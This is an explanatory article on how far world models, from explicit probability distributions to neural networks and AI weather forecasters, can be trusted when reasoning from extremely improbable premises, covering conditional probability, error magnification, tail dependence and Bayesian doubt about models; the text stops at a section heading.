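# Reliability of world models when reasoning from extremely improbable premises

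## What it means to reason from an extremely improbable premise

To reason from a premise is to take it as true and work out what else to expect. People mostly do this with premises they consider likely, or at least open, but they also do it with premises they consider almost certainly false. For example, an engineer asks what a plant will do if all its backup pumps fail together, and a detective asks what follows if the most reliable witness is lying. The answers come from a world model, which is whatever an agent uses to assign probabilities to states of the world. It may be an explicit probability distribution, such as a statistician might write down, or a trained neural network.

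*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu suggests that language models may contain such a representation implicitly, because the text they learn to predict is full of events, actions and consequences. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reserves the term for models of the physical world. It also describes a weakness that matters for improbable premises, which is that the most important events, such as safety-critical failures, may never appear in the training data. A model can still return an answer about such an event, but it is difficult to know how reliable that answer is.

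### Conditional probability and the ratio formula

The standard tool for such questions is conditional probability. P(A|B) stands for the probability of A given B, where B is the premise, or condition. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, has an urn with 3 white and 7 black balls, from which someone draws two without putting the first one back. The chance that the second ball is black is 7/10. Given that the first was white, it is 7/9, since 7 of the 9 remaining balls are black. The same number comes out of the ratio formula:

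P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The probability of white followed by black is 3/10 × 7/9 = 7/30. Dividing this by 3/10, the probability that the first ball is white, gives 7/9. This calculation discards every possibility in which B is false and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1.

Textbooks tend to present the formula as a definition. Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, gives a reason for it, in terms of bets. Imagine a ticket that pays 1 if A and B are both true, pays nothing if B is true and A false, and refunds its price, r, if B is false. Two ordinary tickets do the same job between them: one pays 1 if A and B are both true, and the other pays r if B is false. Their fair prices are P(A and B) and r × (1 − P(B)). Together they must cost r, or the agent would be putting two prices on the same thing. A line of algebra turns this into

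r × P(B) = P(A and B)

which is the ratio formula whenever P(B) is above zero. When P(B) is zero, the equation reads r × 0 = 0, and every r satisfies it. Most of the philosophical trouble with improbable premises starts there. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, concludes that the ratio formula is a constraint on conditional probability in the cases where it applies, and that conditional probability itself is the more basic notion.

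### Tiny, zero and excluded

A premise can be extremely improbable in three ways, and they call for different treatment.

An extremely improbable premise may have a tiny but positive probability. Suppose a household robot needs a key that is in the drawer (w1), on the shelf (w2) or stolen (w3), and it assigns these possibilities probabilities of 0.999999, 0.0000002 and 0.0000008. Given the premise that the key is not in the drawer, the ratio formula puts the probability of theft at 0.0000008 / 0.000001, or 0.8. This calculation is as valid for a one-in-a-million premise as for a one-in-two premise, but the seventh decimal place of the robot's probabilities may not reflect anything real.

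The robot's confidence in "if the key is not in the drawer, it is on the Moon" should be the probability that the key is on the Moon given that it is not in the drawer, which is zero. Logic textbooks instead read "if B, then A" as "either B is false or A is true". On that reading, the robot should be at least 99.9999 percent confident in the same conditional, simply because the key is almost certainly in the drawer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives an everyday example. Someone whose partner is going away doubts they will need to call but asks for a phone number in case they do, and would never say "If I do I'll manage by telepathy". People accept some conditionals with unlikely premises and reject others, a distinction that conditional probability preserves and that they would be much worse off without.

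A premise may also have probability zero and still be possible. Hájek imagines an infinitely fine dart thrown at the interval from 0 to 1, with no part of the interval favoured. The chance of hitting exactly 1/4 is zero, and so is the chance of hitting either 1/4 or 3/4. Yet given that the dart hit one of those two points, the probability that it hit 1/4 is surely 1/2. The ratio formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Any assignment of real-number probabilities to the points of an interval must give some of them zero. At most n mutually exclusive outcomes can each have a probability of 1/n or more, so the outcomes with positive probability can be listed one after another, but an interval has too many points to list.

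The obvious fix is to replace each point with a short interval and let the intervals shrink. With equal intervals, the answer is 1/2. But if the interval around 1/4 is always twice as long as the one around 3/4, the answer is 2/3 however short the intervals become. Hájek makes the same point with strips around the Earth's equator that are wider in the west than in the east. The choice of intervals therefore needs a separate justification, which symmetry provides in the case of the dart.

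The remaining possibility is that the model gives the premise a probability of zero, although the premise may be true. Ordinary learning produces this situation. An agent that sees a die land on an odd number, and updates on that observation, gives "even" a probability of zero from then on. If it misread the die, no further updating by the ratio formula can raise that probability. A neural network that outputs probabilities seldom assigns exactly zero, but a situation unlike anything in its training data can cause a similar problem, because the network still outputs a probability that the data does little or nothing to support.

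### The robot that is certain

If the robot is instead certain that the key is in the drawer, it gives the drawer a probability of 1 and the shelf and theft 0 each. What should it expect if the key is not in the drawer?

The robot's current probabilities do not determine what it would believe if it found the drawer empty. Stalnaker shows that when P(B) is zero, the values of P(A|B) are logically independent of the unconditional probabilities. Two robots could agree on every unconditional probability, and so make the same bets now about where the key is, yet on finding the drawer empty one would go straight to the shelf and the other would call the police. Stalnaker requires only that the opinions an agent would hold under the premise include the premise and be coherent. Here, w1 must get zero and w2 and w3 must add up to 1, but any split between shelf and theft is allowed. Recording which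 split a robot favours takes more than a list of unconditional probabilities. It requires something such as a Popper function, which takes P(A|B) as basic and can define it even when B has probability zero.

Philosophers disagree about whether we should want probabilities conditional on zero-probability propositions. Hájek thinks some of their values are beyond dispute, since the probability of any possible proposition given itself must be 1. Easwaran accepts them in cases like the dart, but not for premises that an agent has completely ruled out. On this view, "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy then someone else did" sounds right only because we allow that our knowledge of the assassination is fallible. An agent that has completely ruled out a premise should first give up the belief that excludes it, and then use the conditional probabilities of the revised state. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't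 Always Get What You Want*, is more sceptical and finds that probabilities conditional on zero-probability propositions are mostly more trouble than they are worth.

Easwaran's proposal describes what a sensible agent does, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved. The robot still has to move from certainty about the drawer to some division of probability between shelf and theft, and its present probabilities provide no guidance for that revision. The robot can't ignore the question, because the drawer may in fact be empty.

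### Learning that B, and supposing that B had been so

"What if the key is not in the drawer?" has a near neighbour, "What if the key had not been in the drawer?", and the two can have very different answers. The standard illustration is a pair of sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy:

- If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, someone else would have.

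Most people accept the first and reject the second. Philosophers usually credit the pair to Ernest Adams, but his 1970 sentences were about whether Kennedy would be alive today, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*.

Eva, Shear and Fitelson explain the contrast in *Four Approaches to Supposition*. The "did not" sentence calls for the opinions one would have on learning that Oswald did not shoot. Anyone who learned this would still believe that Kennedy was shot, and would conclude that there was another gunman. This is conditioning, which treats B as evidence about everything else. The "had not" sentence calls for subjunctive supposition, in which one imagines a small miracle that stops Oswald and holds fixed whatever does not depend on him. On this supposition there is no second gunman, so Kennedy leaves Dallas unharmed.

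The ratio formula is the usual rule for conditioning. For subjunctive supposition, Eva and colleagues use imaging, which the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1976. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and each world has its own share of probability. Both rules move the probability from worlds where B is false to worlds where B is true. Conditioning spreads it over all the B-worlds in proportion to the probability they already have, while imaging moves each world's share to the B-world most similar to it.

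The two answers can differ by at most 1 − P(B). Under either rule, A ends up with P(A and B), which it had from the start, plus some part of the displaced probability, which totals 1 − P(B). If B has a probability of 0.99, the answers agree to within 0.01, so the choice of rule hardly matters. If B has a probability of one in a million, the limit is 0.999999, and the answer depends almost entirely on how the rule moves the displaced probability. The two answers can still agree, as they do for an unrelated coin toss, which stays at 1/2 under both rules.

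The nearly certain robot shows how much conditioning and imaging can differ. Suppose the robot put the key in the drawer itself this morning, after hesitating between the drawer and the shelf. Conditioning on an empty drawer then gives theft a probability of 0.8. But if the key had not been in the drawer, it would have been on the shelf. This makes w2 the world most similar to w1, so imaging moves the drawer's whole 0.999999 to w2 and leaves theft at 0.0000008. Imaging involves no division, so it also gives an answer for the fully certain robot. That answer is of little use to a robot that has just found the drawer empty and needs to work out what this is evidence of.

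Causal models offer another way to make subjunctive supposition precise. In these models, arrows run from causes to effects, and intervening on a variable means deleting the arrows into it and setting its value. *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) uses the example of an office fire alarm. The probability of a fire is 0.005, and the alarm sounds in 98 percent of fires and 15 percent of the time when there is no fire. Conditioning on the alarm raises the probability of fire to 0.032. Intervening to set off the alarm leaves it at 0.005, because an alarm set off by intervention is not evidence of fire. The probability that people evacuate is 0.98 either way, because evacuation is an effect of the alarm.

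If the false-alarm rate falls from 15 percent to 0.01 percent, the alarm becomes a rare event, with a probability of about 0.005. Conditioning on the alarm now raises the probability of fire to 0.98, while intervening on it still leaves that probability at 0.005. An event that almost never happens without a particular cause is strong evidence for that cause, and an intervention removes this evidence.

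Imaging and intervention are closely related. Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, proves that in causal models without loops, the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities. The converse does not hold in general. Gebharter and colleagues point out that imaging with a badly chosen measure of similarity can change the probabilities of B's causes, which a subjunctive supposition should leave unchanged. Interventions are limited too. "Not in the drawer" means "on the shelf or stolen", but an intervention has to specify where the key goes. Pearl, in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, notes that the structural account of interventions excludes such disjunctive actions, and he uses imaging to handle them.

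In everyday language, only the verb form distinguishes the two kinds of supposition, so it is easy to answer the wrong question. *CoBe*, by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, sets out the Oswald case as two separate formal queries and gives examples of frontier language models making this mistake.

### Defined, coherent, accurate

Suppose the robot reports that the probability of theft, given an empty drawer, is 0.8. One can judge this figure by three separate standards.

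The weakest standard is that the conditional probability be defined. The ratio formula defines it for the nearly certain robot but not for the certain one. A language model will return some number for almost any premise, so it meets this standard easily, and we learn very little from the fact that it does.

Coherence is a stricter requirement. An agent is coherent if its probability judgements agree with one another under the laws of probability. Suppose the robot judges that, if the drawer is empty, the probability that the key was stolen is 0.8 and the probability that it is on the shelf is 0.5. These judgements are incoherent wherever the key actually is. The robot would pay 1.30 for two conditional tickets that each pay 1, although only one can win. It gets its money back if the key is in the drawer, but loses at least 0.30 if the drawer is empty. A robot that is certain the key is in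 the drawer might object that this loss can never happen. Stalnaker's stricter test rules out that defence by requiring coherence under each supposition separately, including suppositions the agent believes false.

A judgement's accuracy depends on how well it matches the world. The two robots that were certain of the drawer, one of which would search the shelf and the other call the police, can both be perfectly coherent, but in a given house at least one of them will be wrong. Stalnaker says the rules for such hypothetical opinions provide no procedure for finding the right answers, "any more than logic provides criteria for truth".

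Experience corrects these errors slowly, if at all, because a conditional ticket pays out or loses only when its condition is true. If the drawer is empty one time in a million, the nearly certain robot would have to open it a million times, on average, to test its beliefs about empty drawers once. Subjunctive suppositions are even harder to check. If the key was in the drawer this morning, no later event will show where it would have been otherwise.

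## Why small errors in a model become large under rare conditions

A world model with only small errors in its probabilities can still be badly wrong about what follows from a rare premise. The ratio formula for conditional probability divides by the probability of the premise, and dividing by a very small number magnifies any error.

### How wrong a conditional probability can be

Let P stand for the true probabilities and Q for the model's, and suppose that the two differ by at most δ on every event. Split the premise B into the part where A is true and the part where A is false. The model's errors on the two parts are

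d1 = P(A and B) − Q(A and B)

d2 = P(B and not A) − Q(B and not A)

With r short for Q(A|B), a few lines of algebra give

P(A|B) − Q(A|B) = ((1 − r) × d1 − r × d2) / P(B)

The top of this fraction is a weighted average of d1 and −d2, and neither of those can exceed δ in size. So

|P(A|B) − Q(A|B)| ≤ δ / P(B)

*DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025) has a version of this result with 2δ in place of δ. Its proof starts from the errors on "A and B" and on B as a whole. Tracking the errors on "A and B" and "not A and B" separately reduces 2δ to δ. The argument also works with P and Q exchanged, so Q(B) can replace P(B) in the bound. This is useful because an agent knows its own Q(B) but usually not the true P(B).

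If a model's probability for every event is within δ = 0.001 of the truth, the error in its conditional probabilities is at most 0.01 for a premise with probability 0.1, and at most 0.1 for a premise with probability 0.01. When the premise's probability falls to 0.001, the bound reaches 1. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative for premises that rare or rarer. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 for a one-in-a-million premise, a model would have to be within 0.00000001 of the truth on every event.

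Errors as large as the bound allows do occur. The nearly certain household robot gave theft a probability of 0.0000008 and the shelf 0.0000002. A second robot might reverse these probabilities. The two robots would then differ by at most 0.0000006 on any event, which no ordinary test of their beliefs would detect. But given an empty drawer, the first would put the probability of theft at 0.8 and the second at 0.2. This gap of 0.6 is exactly 0.0000006 divided by the one-in-a-million probability of an empty drawer.

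### Why training and data do little about it

Networks that output probabilities mostly learn by minimising log loss, which is −log Q(x) whenever the outcome x occurs. A model with the true probabilities would have the lowest possible average loss. Any other model's average loss is higher by an amount called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), which is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes drawn from P. The chain rule for this divergence splits it into three pieces:

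D(P‖Q) = (divergence on whether B happens) + P(B) × (divergence given B) + P(not B) × (divergence given not B)

No piece can be negative, so

divergence given B ≤ D(P‖Q) / P(B)

This is the log-loss counterpart of the δ/P(B) bound, and the equation above it shows why training barely penalises errors in rare contexts. Suppose that A always happens when B does, but the model gives A only a 1 percent chance. The divergence given B is then log 100, or about 4.6, which is large. But if B has a probability of one in a million, the error adds only 0.0000046 to the average loss. An improvement of 0.001 in everyday contexts lowers the loss about 200 times as much as fixing this prediction completely. Training adjusts a network to reduce the average loss, so the mistake has very little effect on those adjustments. Language models make errors of this kind on rare sequences of words.

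In practice the average runs over a finite sample, which may not contain B at all. The chance that a million independent draws all miss a one-in-a-million event is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 0.37. When that happens, the training loss contains no term for B, and the model's answer given B depends entirely on how it generalises from other cases. A single case of B helps little, because it shows only whether A was true that time. Estimating P(A|B) to within 0.1, with 95 percent confidence, can take about 100 cases of B, which would require about 100 million draws.

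Statisticians have looked for methods that guarantee good predictions under each condition separately, whatever the distribution of the data. Conformal prediction, for example, outputs a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. The guarantee holds on average over all cases, so a method could satisfy it by being right in every common case and wrong in the rarest tenth. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that exact guarantees for each condition are impossible without assumptions about the distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) explains that when the conditions vary continuously, any method that met such a guarantee for all distributions would have to return a trivial set of answers, too broad to be useful. Trusting a prediction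 from a rare premise therefore requires assumptions about how the world works.

### What more data can promise

Data can correct a model in the long run, under a condition given by a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. In the theorem, an agent sees an endless sequence of observations generated by the true probabilities P, and updates its own probabilities Q by the ratio formula after each one. If P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, meaning that every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P, then with P-probability 1 the largest difference between the two sets of forecasts, over all events, shrinks towards zero. This is called merging of opinions. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents it as a result about people who start with different prior beliefs and come to agree.

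Absolute continuity is a strict condition. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but an agent is certain it is fair. The agent gives every finite run of heads and tails a positive probability, so it never observes anything it considered impossible. But it gives probability zero to the long-run frequency settling at 0.6, which is what will happen, and it never learns. If another agent spreads its belief evenly over every bias between 0 and 1, its forecasts of the next toss become accurate. But it also gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.6, so its opinions never fully merge with the truth.

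Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, show that absolute continuity is both sufficient and essentially necessary for merging. The sufficiency result also assumes that probabilities add up over infinite lists of mutually exclusive events, and they give a counterexample without that assumption. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) finds absolute continuity a natural assumption when the theorem describes what a Bayesian forecaster believes will happen to its disagreement with someone else, but restrictive and less natural under other readings.

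The theorem gives only a limited guarantee for rare premises. The forecasts that merge are conditional on the history that actually occurred. Suppose that after t observations the largest remaining difference between forecasts is δ(t), and the agent asks what would follow if some unlikely event B came next. The earlier bound limits the error to δ(t) divided by the current probability of B. If that probability stays above some fixed positive level, the answer eventually becomes reliable. But at any time there may be premises with probability below δ(t), and for these the agent has no guarantee. The theorem also does not specify how quickly δ(t) shrinks.

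### Two models that part company in the extremes

A standard example with continuous data, from finance and hydrology, involves two quantities X and Y, such as the losses on two investments. A copula describes how the two vary together, separately from how each behaves alone. The Gaussian copula takes this dependence from the normal distribution, and the t copula takes it from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. Both have a correlation parameter, here 0.5, and the t copula also has a degrees-of-freedom parameter, here 4.

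The table gives the probability that Y is extreme given that X is equally extreme. For instance, "top 1%" means that each quantity is in the highest 1% of its own distribution.

| How extreme | Gaussian copula | t copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Top 10% | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Top millionth | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.25 |

The two models give the same probability that both losses are in their top half, and roughly the same probability that both are in their top tenth. In a thousand observations, the Gaussian copula predicts an average of 1.3 cases in which both are in their top 1%, and the t copula predicts 2.9, so counting such cases would not quickly show which model is right. If the first loss is at its one-in-a-million level, the chance that the second is too is about one in four under the t copula but remote under the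 Gaussian. The probabilities of both losses occurring together differ by only about 0.00000025, but conditioning on the first loss means dividing by its probability of one in a million, which makes the difference about 0.25.

The bottom row comes from formulas in *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012). With ν degrees of freedom and correlation ρ, the limit for the t copula is 2T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))), where T is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. The limit for the Gaussian copula is zero for any correlation below 1, as *Non-linear dependences in finance* (2013) points out. Two variables can therefore be strongly correlated in ordinary data and almost independent in the extremes.

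The phrase "almost independent" can mislead, however. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* notes that some dependence remains in the Gaussian tail even though the limit is zero. In the table, an extreme X still makes a one-in-a-million Y more than 4,000 times as likely.

A large enough sample would distinguish these two models by their overall fit. But the t copula comes closer to the Gaussian as its degrees of freedom increase, and at 10 degrees of freedom its limit is still about 0.08. For any amount of data, some model fits about as well as the Gaussian but gives a different answer far enough into the tail.

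### When rarity does no harm

The δ/P(B) bound describes the worst case, and many conditional predictions are far more accurate than it guarantees. Suppose a minor candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of winning an election. If the candidate wins, a fair coin tossed the next morning still has a 1/2 probability of landing heads. We can know this without ever having seen the candidate win, because the election does not affect the coin. If a model treats the two as independent and its probability of heads is within 0.001 of the true value, its probability of heads given the win is also within 0.001 of the true value, however unlikely the win is.

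The coin is an example of modularity. Many mechanisms keep working the same way when something elsewhere changes, and a model that represents them separately can learn each one where data are plentiful and apply it where data are scarce. An engineer who knows how heat flows through a plant when water stops moving can predict what happens if all the backup pumps fail together, without having seen it happen. Modularity is probably the best reason to trust any prediction from a very improbable premise.

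Data from elections that ordinary candidates won cannot prove that coins behave normally when an extremely improbable candidate wins. We assume they do because we know something about coins. For other premises, such knowledge is weaker, and sometimes the premise is rare because it requires a mechanism to have broken.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under many unfamiliar conditions must have learned something close to the true mechanisms. The conditions are interventions that change the process generating the agent's data, such as a shift in the distribution of one variable. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible decision. If its regret stays within a bound over a large set of these changes, one can recover an approximate causal model from its policies, and the model is exact if the agent is optimal.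 Researchers already knew the converse, that a causal model is enough to keep regret low. The theorem does not show whether ordinary training produces such an agent, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next turn in taxi rides across Manhattan. The network trained on shortest routes chose a legal next turn nearly 100 percent of the time, and 97 percent of its complete routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then introduced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random. The detours did not change which streets exist, but when each turn had a 1 percent chance of replacement, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent.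 It fell to 8 percent at a 10 percent chance, and to zero at 50 percent.

A network that learned from random walks through the same streets did much better. With half of its turns replaced, 97 percent of its routes were still valid, and with three-quarters replaced, 74 percent were. Random walks constantly leave the shortest route, so detours were not rare for this network. It was also larger and learned from about 30 times as many routes, which may explain part of the difference.

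Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map that each network's routes implied, found streets with physically impossible directions, and concluded that the networks had not learned the true map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found evidence that at least the random-walk network had learned a faithful map. They could identify 99.6 percent of intersections from its internal activity with at least 90 percent accuracy, and when they altered its internal record of the taxi's position, the predicted turns changed to match the new position.

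The errors came from how the network tracked the taxi's position on that map. The internal signal for the current position became much weaker when a taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. These states made up 0.1 percent of states in ordinary data but 5.4 percent in the test routes. Other intersections interfered with the weakened signal, and the network sometimes proposed a turn that was legal somewhere else. Strengthening the signal or suppressing the interference restored much of the performance. So a network can represent a stable mechanism accurately and still fail to apply it in situations that almost never occurred in training.

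In other cases the network may not have learned the mechanism at all. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted planetary positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation the predictions account for) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They got a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model given the planets' true masses, velocities and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

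That experiment used a new task and ordinary orbits, but it is relevant to rare premises because it shows that accurate prediction is weak evidence of how a network will extrapolate. Gravity is the same in every solar system, but a model benefits from this only if it has learned gravity rather than shortcuts that happen to give the same orbits.

### Weather beyond the training data

The largest tests so far have been of AI weather models. Traditional forecasts solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and these equations also hold in record-breaking weather. AI models learn instead from a few decades of past weather, and they now match or beat traditional forecasts on most standard measures.

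Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether the AI weather model FourCastNet could forecast the strongest storms after they were removed from its training data. They trained one version on all the data, which covered 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they deleted every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. To control for the smaller dataset, they trained a third version with a random quarter of the data removed but the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times from different starting points and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

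The full version and the randomly reduced one forecast these storms fairly well, but the version without strong storms did not. In its forecasts, intensification slowed sharply near 988 hectopascals and pressure barely fell below 980, although the real storms fell below 970. When started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. This is the closest of the weather tests to reasoning from an improbable premise, because the starting condition itself was outside the training data. Nothing in the output indicated a problem, and this version scored about as well as the others on global weather and weaker cyclones.

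The model could transfer some knowledge between places. Versions that had lost the strong storms of only one ocean basin, the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, did much better there than the version that had lost them everywhere. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, the model without Pacific examples performed about as well as the full one. The model needed examples of the same mechanism, since strong storms outside the tropics, which have equally low pressure but a different physical cause, did not help. Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, the subject of *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, may be a natural example of this transfer. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, cite the successful forecast of that rainfall by GraphCast, another AI model, as a sign that models can generalise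 to new events that resemble past extremes elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues collected every occasion in 2020 when a location on land broke its monthly record from 1979 to 2017, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared three AI models with HRES, the main high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on the records at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors on these records grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. The researchers inferred that the models had a structural problem with extrapolation, and thought that newer, probabilistic AI models would probably share it.

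Two studies from October 2026 suggest that a model can make larger errors the further a record is exceeded without failing to extrapolate. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single number for each place and time, and training on squared error makes that number an average over possible outcomes. An average will look too mild whenever something extreme happens. Suppose a perfect forecaster expects 38°C, give or take 2°C, at a place where the record is 40°C. On every day that breaks the record, the forecast is more than 2°C too low, and the error grows with the margin above the record. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that this pattern therefore doesn't prove a failure to extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, and also compared the models on occasions when the forecast, instead of the observation, exceeded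 the record. HRES still performed better. But a comparison between models that output probabilities is fairer.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI models with the European Centre's ensemble, a set of physics-based forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, for heat over land in 2022. For record heat three days ahead, the AI models' Brier scores, which measure the average squared error of the probabilities, were 24 and 21 percent better than the ensemble's. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39 to 45 percent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2, the better AI model. WeatherNext 2's probabilities were also close to the right size, with 0.97 records observed for every one forecast, against 1.48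 for the physics-based ensemble.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI models with the same physics-based ensemble at increasing margins beyond the old records. For heat, the AI models' advantage grew with the margin, partly because the ensemble predicted too many extreme records. The AI models also did better on cold records in almost every comparison. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme and the forecasts longer.

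These findings refute the general claim that AI weather models fail beyond historical records, but they don't refute the result of the cyclone experiment. The weather a few days before a record may have been fairly normal, so the model does not always start from a rare premise. Weather that sets a local record may also be common elsewhere in the world. Sun and colleagues, however, removed strong cyclones across the whole tropics from the training data, so their model had no similar event to learn from.

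AI models also forecast some features of real cyclones better than others. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The best model, FGN, located the storm better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, but the peak winds it forecast were still too weak. Large-scale winds, which are common, mostly determine a cyclone's path, while its peak intensity depends on rare conditions. Paths can also be unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, an older AI model, beat traditional models on cyclone tracks overall from 2020 to 2024 but did worse than they did on rare sudden turns.

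Intensity forecasts have since improved, helped by more data about the storms themselves. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which learns from a dedicated cyclone database as well as general atmospheric data. It forecasts intensity better than HAFS, a specialised regional model, although its input is far coarser.

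## When the premise is evidence that the model is wrong

The cyclone model trained without strong storms still produced forecasts when it started from a storm stronger than any in its training data. A human forecaster who sees weather that a model treats as practically impossible can also conclude that the model may be wrong. Someone who merely supposes an improbable premise can draw the same conclusion, because conditioning treats the premise as something learned. Such a premise can therefore remove the reason for using the model at all, as well as magnify its errors.

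### Bayes' rule applied to models

Suppose a plant has three backup pumps. In the engineer's preferred model, M, they fail independently, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so all three fail together with a probability of 10⁻⁹. The engineer is 99.9 percent sure of M. The other 0.1 percent goes to a rival model, R, in which a shared weakness disables all three pumps with a probability of 10⁻³. Let E be the premise that all three have failed. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability that the model gives to E:

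M: 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 10⁻⁹

R: 0.001 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

It then rescales the two products so that they add up to 1. R's product is about a thousand times as large as M's, so M's probability drops from 0.999 to about 0.001.

A prediction from E is an average over the two models, weighted by these new probabilities:

P(A|E) = P(M|E) × P(A|E, M) + P(R|E) × P(A|E, R)

Let A be the proposition that the emergency generator will start. Its probability is 0.99 under M but 0.5 under R, because whatever disabled the pumps may have affected the generator too. The weighted average is about 0.50. Replacing M's 0.99 with any other probability would change this average by less than 0.001.

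Giving a low probability to what happened does not by itself discredit a model. Any particular sequence of 30 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 10⁻⁹, but seeing one doesn't show that the coin is unfair. R replaces M as the more probable model only because R gave E a much higher probability than M did and was not too improbable to begin with.

### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed a well-known case of this kind in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a chapter of his probability textbook. In telepathy experiments that Soal and Bateman reported in 1954, Gloria Stewart guessed cards with a 1 in 5 chance of being right each time. Over 37,100 trials, the expected number of correct guesses by chance was 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. According to the report, she made 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations above the expected number.

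In the part of the chapter titled *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, Jaynes first compares how probable this score would be by chance and if Stewart were telepathic. The probability of exactly 9,410 correct guesses is roughly 10⁻¹³⁹ by pure chance, but about 0.005 for a telepath with a true success rate of 25.36 percent. Jaynes put the prior probability of extrasensory perception at about 10⁻¹⁰. If chance and telepathy were the only possibilities, the score would make telepathy practically certain despite that low prior.

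But the reported score has other possible explanations. Someone may have made recording errors or left out Stewart's bad days, Stewart may have used a hidden mirror, or the experimenters may have invented the data. Jaynes groups these under "deception" and considers each more probable than telepathy. Each could also produce the score about as easily as telepathy could. The table shows the result if deception has a prior probability of 10⁻⁴, a figure chosen for illustration.

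| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Probability of the score | Probability after the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.9999 | 10⁻¹³⁹ | about 10⁻¹³² |
| Telepathy | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.005 | 0.000001 |
| Deception | 10⁻⁴ | 0.005 | 0.999999 |

Jaynes slightly overstates the case when he concludes that sensational reports of this kind defeat their own purpose, since telepathy is now 10,000 times as probable as before. But its probability can't rise above one in a million however many cards Stewart guesses correctly, because every further success supports deception equally well. If a new experiment ruled out cheating and error, we should expect her to score about 20 percent, as we did at the start, although we no longer believe that chance produced her first score.

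Betty Markwick supported the suspicion of deception in 1978, when she showed that Soal had manipulated data from experiments with another subject, Basil Shackleton. Diaconis (1978) cites Soal and Bateman's work in discussing a more innocent problem, that researchers often have not settled which outcomes would count as evidence of ESP.

Reasoning like this can also lead people to reject the truth. Jaynes recalls that educated people dismissed meteorites as folklore until French scientists studied the stones that fell at L'Aigle in 1803. When Jaynes and a student, G. L. Bretthorst, announced a method of signal analysis that improved resolution by orders of magnitude, colleagues at first did not believe them. They won acceptance by giving away the program so that doubters could test it on their own data, which made deception less probable. More impressive results of their own could not have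 done that.

### The chance that a calculation is wrong

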